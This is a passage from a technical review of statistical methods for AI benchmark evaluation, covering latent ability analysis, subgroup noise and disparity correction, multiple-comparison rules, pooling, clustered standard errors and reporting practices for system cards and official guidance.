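where *θ₁ᵢ* and *θ₂ᵢ* are the model's abilities, *βⱼ* reflects the question's difficulty, and *a₁ⱼ* and *a₂ⱼ* are the weights of the two abilities on that question. If the weights are 0.2 and 1.5, one extra unit of the first ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.2, while one extra unit of the second multiplies them by 4.5. The question is then mainly a test of the second ability, whatever its benchmark is called.

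The method uses the table to estimate each model's strength on each ability and the difficulty and weights of every question, without information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks measured what their makers intended, but there were exceptions:

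- BBQ, which evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, depended much more on general reasoning. A low score may partly mean that a model misunderstood the questions, which also complicates the results of Boufaied and colleagues.
- WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, and Ai2 counts a failure to provide it as the desired result. Models with stronger reasoning tended to get worse scores.
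- HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions measured safety, but requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did so much less.
- WildJailbreak combines harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should not refuse. The harmful requests were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to reasoning, so a single average mixes the two.

These results are correlations across 100 models and do not show how any one model arrives at its answers. The two abilities also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a collection with many tests of languages or long documents might produce other abilities.

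### Wrong, cut-off and unreadable answers

A score of 0 can mean that the model gave a wrong answer, that it ran out of space before answering, or that the grader could not read the reply. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separated these cases in 2,550 replies from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. The questions came from MATH and the science test ARC-Challenge. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, the MATH results were:

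| Result | Qwen (450 replies) | DeepSeek (300 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 373 (82.9%) | 225 (75.0%) |
| Complete, but marked wrong | 24 (5.3%) | 68 (22.7%) |
| Cut off before an answer | 49 (10.9%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Other, mostly unreadable | 4 (0.9%) | 2 (0.7%) |

Accuracy alone shows that Qwen was 8 points ahead. The breakdown also shows that most of Qwen's failures were replies that hit the token limit, so a higher limit might fix many of them. Yang and Hou tried a limit of 8,192 tokens on DeepSeek, and none of its replies was cut off before an answer. Of the five replies that had been cut off at the lower limit, three were now right and two were wrong. The ARC-Challenge replies had no such problems at either limit.

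Most of DeepSeek's failures were complete answers that the grading program had marked wrong. Yang and Hou had three LLM judges recheck 164 failures from both families, including DeepSeek's replies at the higher limit. All three judges agreed that 118 were correct. With these corrections, DeepSeek led Qwen by 7 points on MATH at the lower limit.

The comparison behind that reversal is unfair because the judges rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures at that limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Most of Qwen's other failures were replies cut off before an answer, so the judges had nothing to recheck. The three judges were language models and could share the same mistakes, though all of them graded a separate set of 100 clear-cut answers perfectly. A fair comparison would apply the same rechecking rule to both families and report cut-off replies separately.

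## Telling real subgroup differences from noise and confounding

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every kind of item, and an evaluator tests it on 20 subgroups of 50 items each. Each subgroup's score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 69% and the highest about 90%. A report would show a gap of about 21 points between the best and worst subgroups, although the model is equally good on all of them.

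Scores from larger subgroups are less noisy. GPT-5's score of 54% in Wolof came from 1,273 questions, so its standard error is only 1.4 points, and chance can't explain a 39-point gap from English. But many subgroups have a few dozen items or fewer, especially when evaluators combine features such as age, race and gender.

### Why measured gaps are too large

Chance tends to push subgroup scores apart, so most measures of disparity are too high on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrated this for six measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the ratio of the two. For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error:

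expected variance of the scores = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the opening example, the true variance is 0 and the squared standard errors are 32, so the scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. An evaluator can estimate the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and report 0 if the result is negative.

The error also distorts comparisons between features. If an evaluator divides the same test set into 15 age groups and, separately, into 40 languages, the language groups are smaller and their scores noisier. The model's scores will seem to vary more by language than by age even if the true variation is the same.

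The *bootstrap*, a common way to get an interval for a disparity measure, draws many new samples from the observed results and recalculates the measure on each. Lum and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% intervals contained zero, even with the correction, because resampling adds a second round of noise. When they subtracted both rounds, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

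They then trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured what share of the high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggests a real disparity, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, so these data can't show whether there is a disparity.

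### Intervals for small subgroups

A corrected variance can show that subgroups differ, but not which ones are worse. Identifying those requires a separate interval for each subgroup. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, works badly for small subgroups. If a model gets all 50 items in a subgroup right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

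Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend simple Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which for a score *p* on *n* items is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Right answers out of 50 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
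|---|---|---|
| 35 (70%) | 57% to 83% | 56% to 81% |
| 48 (96%) | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% |
| 50 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The Wilson interval for 35 right answers out of 50 includes 80%, so a score of 70% is compatible with no weakness. But even good intervals aren't enough with 20 subgroups, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

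### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the evaluator requires 80% accuracy in every subgroup. The four lowest of the 20 subgroups score 60%, 64%, 68% and 70%, and the rest score at least 72%. For each subgroup, the evaluator calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a score this low or lower if the true accuracy were 80%. The evaluator could then apply any of three rules for flagging subgroups, and each rule would flag a different set.

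| Score | p-value | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.001 | Flag | Flag (limit 0.005) | Flag |
| 64% | 0.006 | Flag | Flag (limit 0.010) | No flag |
| 68% | 0.031 | Flag | No flag (limit 0.015) | No flag |
| 70% | 0.061 | Flag | No flag (limit 0.020) | No flag |

Without a correction, the evaluator flags every p-value up to 0.1, which would produce up to two false flags on average if all 20 subgroups were fine. The *Bonferroni* correction flags only p-values up to 0.1/20 = 0.005, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 10%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with *i* × 0.1/20. It flags the subgroup with the last p-value within its limit and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags, the *false discovery rate*, below 10%.

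The best rule for judging subgroup results depends on the consequences of a mistake. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group for poor performance from certifying that a group is safe. Flagging a group by mistake leads to an unnecessary investigation, but a mistaken certification may leave people exposed to a faulty system. Cherian and Candès therefore limit the false discovery rate for flags, but for certificates they calculate bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence.

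They tried the flagging method on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, using records of 6,781 people divided into 58 groups by race, gender and age. The method flagged a group if there was good evidence that its false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool rated high-risk) was more than 5 points above average. It held the false discovery rate at 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups, but calculates the p-values differently.

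A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the comparisons included in it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and the mode of access affect chatbots' answers, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests. It left out secondary tests, such as analyses of single benchmarks, and labelled them exploratory. This is reasonable if researchers choose the main tests before seeing the results. An evaluator who tries 200 subgroups and reports the worst 20 has to correct for all 200.

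Testing a suspected subgroup on new items avoids most of these difficulties, as it does for subgroups found by search. The evaluator makes one comparison instead of 20, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. If the requirement is 80% accuracy and the subgroup's true accuracy is 70%, about 110 new items would give an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. If new items are too expensive or don't exist, as with a rare language or disease, the evaluator has to extract more information from the existing data.

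### Pooling small subgroups

*Partial pooling* moves each subgroup's score towards the overall mean, and moves small subgroups furthest because their scores are least reliable. If σ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across subgroups, the pooled estimate is

γ × (subgroup score) + (1 − γ) × (overall mean), with γ = σ² / (σ² + SE²).

The evaluator estimates σ from all the subgroups together. If σ is 5 points, γ for a subgroup of 50 items is 25/(25 + 32), or 0.44, and a score of 69% becomes about 75%. With 500 items, γ is 0.89, and the same score becomes about 70%.

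Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make a real failure look smaller. Suppose there are 20 subgroups of 50 items each, and the model is 80% accurate on 19 of them and 50% accurate on the other. The mean is 78.5% and σ is 6.7 points, so γ is about 0.58. If the failing subgroup scores exactly 50%, its pooled estimate is 62%. A reader would still see that it is the worst subgroup, but would underestimate how bad it is.

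In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested pooling on the results of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, divided into 34 task types. They repeatedly drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and used each sample to estimate the model's true accuracy on each task type. Plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling towards the overall mean barely reduced it.

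The error fell to 5.9 points when Kawano and colleagues added information about which questions earlier models tended to get wrong. They used this information to adjust each average when the sampled questions were unusually hard or easy, and to predict accuracy on each task type. They then pulled each score towards the prediction for its task type instead of the overall mean, and shared information across task types from the same benchmark. These errors are averages over 34 task types, so they don't show how well the method estimates accuracy on the model's worst task type. If phi-4 had a weakness that earlier models did not share, the prediction would be too high and pooling would make the weakness look smaller.

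Estimates for groups of people can also draw on data from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. Dividing a test sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and gender gave 32 subgroups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The regression estimates the effect of each feature from everyone who has it, so the estimate for these six women also draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80. A separate term for each subgroup lets its estimate differ from what the feature effects predict together, if the data support it.

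The regression's estimates were much more accurate than separate averages for small groups, though simpler pooling methods were about as accurate. The regression's advantage is its reliable intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Intervals matter because, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues, more accurate Bayesian estimates don't allow the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. Evaluators who pool should also publish the raw scores and the number of items, so that readers can see how far pooling moved each score.

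### Items that share a source

All the calculations so far assume that items are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages. If a model misunderstands the passage or can't solve the problem, it will probably get several of these items wrong.

Suppose a subgroup's 50 items are five questions on each of ten passages, and for each passage the model gets all five right or all five wrong. The subgroup then provides ten independent results, not 50. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 12.6 points instead of 5.7, so a score of 69% is less than one standard error below 80%.

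Real items are usually less closely related. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which measure the relationship from the data. For *n* items in clusters *c*, where *s*_ic is the score on item *i* of cluster *c* and *s̄* is the mean,

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

The sum covers every pair of items in the same cluster. A pair adds to it if both scores are above the mean or both are below, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. Miller calculated both the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

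| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, ten versions each | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The variance grows with the square of the ratio, so MGSM's 2,500 items give about as much precision as 710 independent items (2,500/1.88²). DROP's 9,622 items give about as much as 1,030 independent items.

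Translating the same problems into each language makes the overall average less certain than using unrelated problems would, but it makes the gap between languages more certain because differences in problem difficulty cancel out. Suppose a model scores 80% on 250 problems in each of two languages, so each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the problems were unrelated, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 3.6 points. If they are translations and the model tends to solve the same ones in both languages, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is only 2.5 points.

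Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals based on them missed the true accuracy too often on small benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes variants of school mathematics problems by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small Qwen model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when every problem had a different pattern, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten patterns.

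In the version with ten patterns, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole patterns raised this to 85%. On tests of 40 programming tasks from two software projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from a single project, they never did, because differences between projects can't be estimated from one project.

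Qiu therefore estimated the correlation within clusters from other data. For clusters of *m* items whose results have correlation ρ, the standard error should grow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). ρ was 0.74 on other GSM-Symbolic problems, so with ten variants per pattern the factor is 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. With this kind of correction, intervals on tests with few patterns or projects contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

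### The NIST mixed model

An evaluator also has to decide whether an interval should allow for the choice of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) gives different methods for benchmark accuracy (on exactly these items) and generalised accuracy (on all items like them). A claim that a model is worse for Swahili speakers is normally about generalised accuracy, because those speakers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

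Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have very different intervals. Suppose a model always gets 70 of a benchmark's 100 items right, gets 20 right half the time and always gets ten wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%. With eight runs per item, the standard error of that figure is 0.8 points, all of it from the 20 unstable items. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, the same 80% has a standard error of 3.4 points, because another 100 items might be harder or easier. Another model that scored 83% with similar standard errors would be significantly better on this benchmark, but not on the wider population of items unless a paired comparison was much more precise.

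Keller and colleagues compared methods on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. A second method uses several runs per item and calculates the uncertainty separately for each kind of accuracy. The third is a *generalised linear mixed model*. In a basic version, the chance *pⱼ* that a model gets item *j* right follows

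log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) = α + uⱼ,

where α reflects the model's ability and *uⱼ* the easiness of the item. The item effects *uⱼ* come from a normal distribution whose variance the evaluator estimates from the data. Averaging *pⱼ* over that distribution gives the generalised accuracy.

All three methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond, but the widths of their intervals differed, as NIST shows in its summary.

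| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, and the widest |
| Several runs per item, without a regression | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | The narrowest |

The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions. If the item effects aren't normally distributed, for example because the items fall into an easy cluster and a hard one, the narrow interval could be misleading. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that the checks can reveal problems in the benchmark.

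The mixed model also splits the variance in the results into variance between questions and variance within them. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", but the table problems had more variance between questions and the logic problems had more within them.

These opposite patterns go together because right-or-wrong scores with a mean of 83% always have a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14, so more variance between questions leaves less within them. All of the variance would be between questions if a model always got the same 83% right and always failed the rest, and all of it would be within questions if the model had an 83% chance on each one. Repeated runs are therefore more useful on "Formal Fallacies", and adding questions is more useful on "Penguins in a Table". NIST also splits the variance this way on Global-MMLU Lite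 to compare languages. A low score in one language may come from particular questions that models consistently fail or from erratic answers to most questions, and a developer would fix these two problems differently.

### Real gaps from a different mix of cases

A gap too large to be chance still may not mean that the model treats a group worse. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that performance gaps are an unreliable sign of bias, because even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently on groups that differ in their health or circumstances. Many studies nevertheless treat such gaps as bias. For example, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in performance between groups of patients.

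Suppose a model predicts a disease from test results. Some patients have clear results, and the best possible prediction for them is right 95% of the time. Others have borderline results, and no prediction from these tests could be right more than 60% of the time. The same test result means the same risk in patient groups 1 and 2, but group 2 has more borderline patients, perhaps because its members have had worse access to care.

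| | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% of 800 | 60% of 200 | 88% |
| Group 2 | 95% of 400 | 60% of 600 | 74% |

The 14-point gap is real and would remain with a million patients. But the model makes the same prediction for patients with the same test results. Without better tests, it can't become more accurate for group 2, so a developer could close the gap only by making it less accurate for group 1.

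Pfohl and colleagues call this situation *covariate shift*: the groups have different characteristics, but the link between characteristics and outcome is the same. They propose a *controlled evaluation*, which calculates

T = (accuracy on the group) − (accuracy on the whole population, reweighted to the group's mix of cases).

For group 2, the evaluator reweights the population to 40% clear and 60% borderline cases. The reweighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60%, or 74%, so T is 0 and the mix of cases explains the whole gap.

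A real disadvantage can still look small on this measure because the population includes the group itself. Suppose the model were right on only 50% of group 2's borderline cases. Group 2's accuracy would fall to 68%, which is 6 points below what group 1 would score with the same mix. But three-quarters of all borderline patients belong to group 2, so the reweighted population would score 69.5% and T would be only −1.5 points. Pfohl and colleagues also describe comparing two groups directly, but this can give a few people very large weights when the groups have little in common.

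T can also be 0 when the model is poor. If the developer had very little training data on borderline cases, the model might be right on only 50% of them in both groups, when 60% was possible. This would hurt group 2 more, since it has more such cases, but T would still be 0. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish errors caused by poor training from unavoidable ones.

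One test of the method used US census data from California to compare racial and ethnic groups on two tasks, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and predicting whether they had public health insurance. Differences in characteristics such as education and occupation explained more of the gaps between groups on the income task. They generally did not explain the gaps on the insurance task, where adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group. The relationship between these characteristics and having public insurance therefore seems to differ between groups, which a table of accuracies alone would not show.

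### When equal scores hide a problem

A difference in the mix of cases between groups can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones in one group, but on only 85% and 60% in another. If 50% of the first group's cases are clear, compared with 80% of the second's, the model scores 80% overall on both.

Reweighting would expose that disadvantage, but it can't correct errors in the records. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, a study of childhood obesity prediction, explains that poor access to insurance and missed diagnoses can make a condition look rarer in a vulnerable group than it is. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 180 in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would score 100% on both groups, yet it would miss 20 sick people in the first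 and 100 in the second. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such an error from the records alone. An evaluator needs outside knowledge of how the records were produced, or a sample of people whom doctors have re-examined.

Small samples can also make groups look equal when they are not. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of returning diabetes patients whom the model missed. Because the intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, they did not conclude that the groups were equal.

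To show that two subgroups perform equally well, the interval for the difference between them must lie entirely within a range small enough not to matter. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) applies this test to the company's own system for automating prior authorisation, the process by which health insurers approve treatment in advance. The audit adjusted for the type of case and set a tolerance of 5 points in either direction. Differences in error rates by sex, age and socioeconomic status were well within that tolerance, but the results for race were less conclusive because some groups had too few cases.

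### The case for reporting raw gaps

Critics of adjustment can reply that people experience the raw error rate, not the adjusted one. Herlihy and colleagues made this point before Pfohl and colleagues' paper appeared, using the example of a speech recognition system that makes more errors for one group because that group's recordings have worse sound. They write that such a benign cause "does not lessen the harm", though knowing about it can lead to a remedy, such as noise-removal software.

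Adjustment can also make it too easy to dismiss a gap. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* reports an algorithm that systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups and failed some fairness tests. The paper gives the high rate of autism in its sample as a likely reason for the failed tests. That may be right, but the affected children would still miss a diagnosis, and the paper warns against relying on the algorithm alone.

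There is less disagreement here than there seems to be, because Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled evaluation in addition to the usual breakdown. In the example of the two patient groups, the raw gap of 14 points shows that group 2 gets worse predictions, and the adjusted gap of 0 shows that a developer should look for better tests before retraining the model on the same tests.

Their argument applies only partly to language model benchmarks. Most benchmark questions have a definite answer that a better model could find, so low scores on hard questions are rarely unavoidable, unlike errors on borderline patients. Differences in difficulty between groups' questions still matter, but benchmark designers can often remove them by using the same questions for every group, as Tamkin and colleagues did. Translated exams do this for languages, if the translations are equally good.

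## What evaluators publish and what they are asked to publish

Most of the checks described so far need the score on every item, and many also need each item's template and subgroup. Evaluators have this information when a test ends, but they seldom publish it. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results.

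### The proposal to publish every item's result

Burnell and colleagues, writing in the journal *Science*, ask evaluators to follow four guidelines:

1. Break results down by any feature of the items that is likely to affect performance, and explain how the averages combine them.
2. Design benchmarks that vary these features systematically, and label every item with them.
3. Publish each system's result on each item, including details such as the response time or the steps it took.
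4. Publish the items' labels and features, so that other people can do their own analyses.

One of their examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening. It did better overall than six radiologists, but a breakdown of the errors showed that it missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace a radiologist with the system. If it also saw the results for each case, it would have a reason to use both.

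In another example, an image classifier was excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied partly on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the photograph's source. It would fail on photographs without those clues. Breakdowns can also show which concepts a system handles poorly. On a spatial reasoning benchmark, systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about the top or bottom of a picture.

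In their guidelines, Burnell and colleagues do not specifically ask for several prompt templates. They were writing about AI in general, including robots and image classifiers, which often have no prompt.

### What readers can do with item-level data

Item-level data can settle a comparison that average scores alone cannot. Suppose models A and B score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 items. Calculated from the averages alone, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance could easily explain it. Now suppose the evaluator also publishes each model's result on every item, and a reader counts them.

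| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 780 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

The models differ on only 60 items, and B wins 40 of those. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of items that only one of the models got right, the standard error of the difference on *n* items is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Here that is 0.8 points. B's lead is 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence that B is better on items of this kind. The reader can work this out without new test runs.

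Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its stated subject. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines a basic deduction test from the bAbI benchmark. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 questions by which models got them right. The three resulting groups matched the correct answers, with nine exceptions. One contained all the questions whose answer was "sheep", another nearly all those whose answer was "wolf", and the third nearly all the rest.

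If the models had differed only in their ability to deduce, the animal's name should not have mattered. Their scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name. A model that often answers "wolf" will get many wolf questions right without deducing anything.

The same researchers looked at MMLU-Pro, whose items carry subject labels such as physics and psychology. The four patterns that best explained the differences between models looked more like types of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts. These descriptions are tentative, because GPT-5 proposed them and the researchers revised them by hand. But if they are right, a breakdown by subject would miss some of the most important differences. Readers need item-level data to try groupings other than those in a published breakdown.

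### Statistics in benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

That percentage is approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate, averaging 0.52 across all the questions. Even if the true share were twice as high, about two-thirds of the papers would still have no error bars or tests. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

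Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for new benchmarks that includes the number of items and a justification for it, an uncertainty estimate for every main score, and an analysis of common errors. They also recommend including items that test known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to rewording. When an ability has several parts, as 61.2% of those in the review did, they recommend measuring each part separately. Few papers would meet every point on the checklist. The original GSM8K paper, for example, gave standard deviations over several runs but no error analysis.

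### System cards and other developer reports

Developers usually describe their own tests of a new model in a technical report or a *system card*, a document about the model's abilities, risks and limits. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, rated how much detail the release reports for 186 models gave on seven social topics. One was performance disparity, meaning differences in a model's performance across groups of people. A report scored 0 if it gave nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

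| Developer | Average detail on performance disparity (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 |
| Cohere | 2.00 |
| Mistral | 1.36 |
| Google | 1.33 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 |
| Meta | 0.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 |
| Ai2 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.00 |

These figures are averages, so they hide variation between reports. OpenAI's 1.18 could come from vague remarks in nearly every report, or from full results in some and nothing in others. The scores also measure the amount of detail, so a thorough account of a badly designed test would score well. The search ended in October 2025, and newer system cards may score differently.

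Reports on bias became less detailed over time, but the quarterly averages for performance disparity have shown no clear trend since 2023. In interviews, developers explained some of the gaps. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another cited a shortage of research staff.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also report that developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 for detail across all seven topics, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. This probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers collected developers' reports model by model and scored a report 0 on any topic it ignored, but they found outside studies by searching for each topic, which would rarely turn up studies that ignored it. The gap is still large enough that someone who wants to know how a model treats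 different groups should look for independent studies as well as the system card.

### The settings behind published scores

An average is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results from sources such as leaderboards and evaluation software, and flags missing information. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

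| What the tool found | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Results without the limit on reply length | 95.6% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

The missing length limits matter because changing the limit alone can greatly change a score, as it did in Verma's GSM8K experiment. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

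Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. If a leaderboard leaves out a temperature setting that the original technical report gives, the tool would count it as missing. The percentages are best read as what someone could learn from the collected records alone.

In 94 of 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and metric, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but so could chance, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does not account for chance. In the earlier example of a model with 95 unstable answers on GPQA-Diamond, two single runs would differ by more than 5 points about 15% of the time, even with identical settings. Reporting standard errors with the scores would help readers judge whether a difference came from settings or chance.

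*Evaluation Cards* also places each score in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a single part of one benchmark, such as the algebra questions in MATH. This makes breakdowns easier to find when someone has published them. But a record can list the prompt template an evaluator used without showing what the score would have been with another.

### A shared archive of responses

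OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, stores item-level data in a common format. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the exact input the model received, so evaluators can store responses to several wordings of one item and compare them later. Records can also include information about the item, such as its subject, which lets evaluators break down scores by those labels if the benchmark's makers supplied them.

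The archive's response table is still far from complete. Its 444 models and 160,000 items form about 71 million possible pairs, and the archive has responses for at most 15% of them. Each dataset includes between 11 and 252 models. A dataset with 11 models may be enough to compare those models, but correlations across so few models are a weak basis for finding broken items.

### Official guidance

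NIST announced a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the NAAIMES guidance still cited AI 800-2 as a draft. NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, covers how to calculate intervals.

In draft passages quoted in Princeton University's comment, NIST suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST also warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis misses. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of each task, how they change when the prompt is reworded, and how severe the worst failures are.

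Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups wrote in the US National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. For uses such as housing, lending and health care, they want results broken down by legally protected characteristics, including race, sex and disability. When NFHA tried the draft's approach on language models that recommend houses to buyers, automated scoring missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which staff found by reading the raw data.

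*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), tells evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, using a mean for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk assessment. It also asks them to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and keep full logs.

NAAIMES's advice on prompts is mainly about how to find a good one. It recommends that evaluators record each version they try and its effect, and that they choose the final prompt on different items from those used for the reported score. This prevents them from picking a prompt that happened to suit the test items. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. On a small benchmark, though, this split makes the final score less precise.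 GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 items left for the final score, with a standard error of 5 to 6 points at 80% accuracy.

A log of the prompts tried during tuning is also a poor substitute for a distribution over templates. The evaluator chose each new prompt to improve on the last, so the set does not represent what users write.

| Source | Variation across prompts | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
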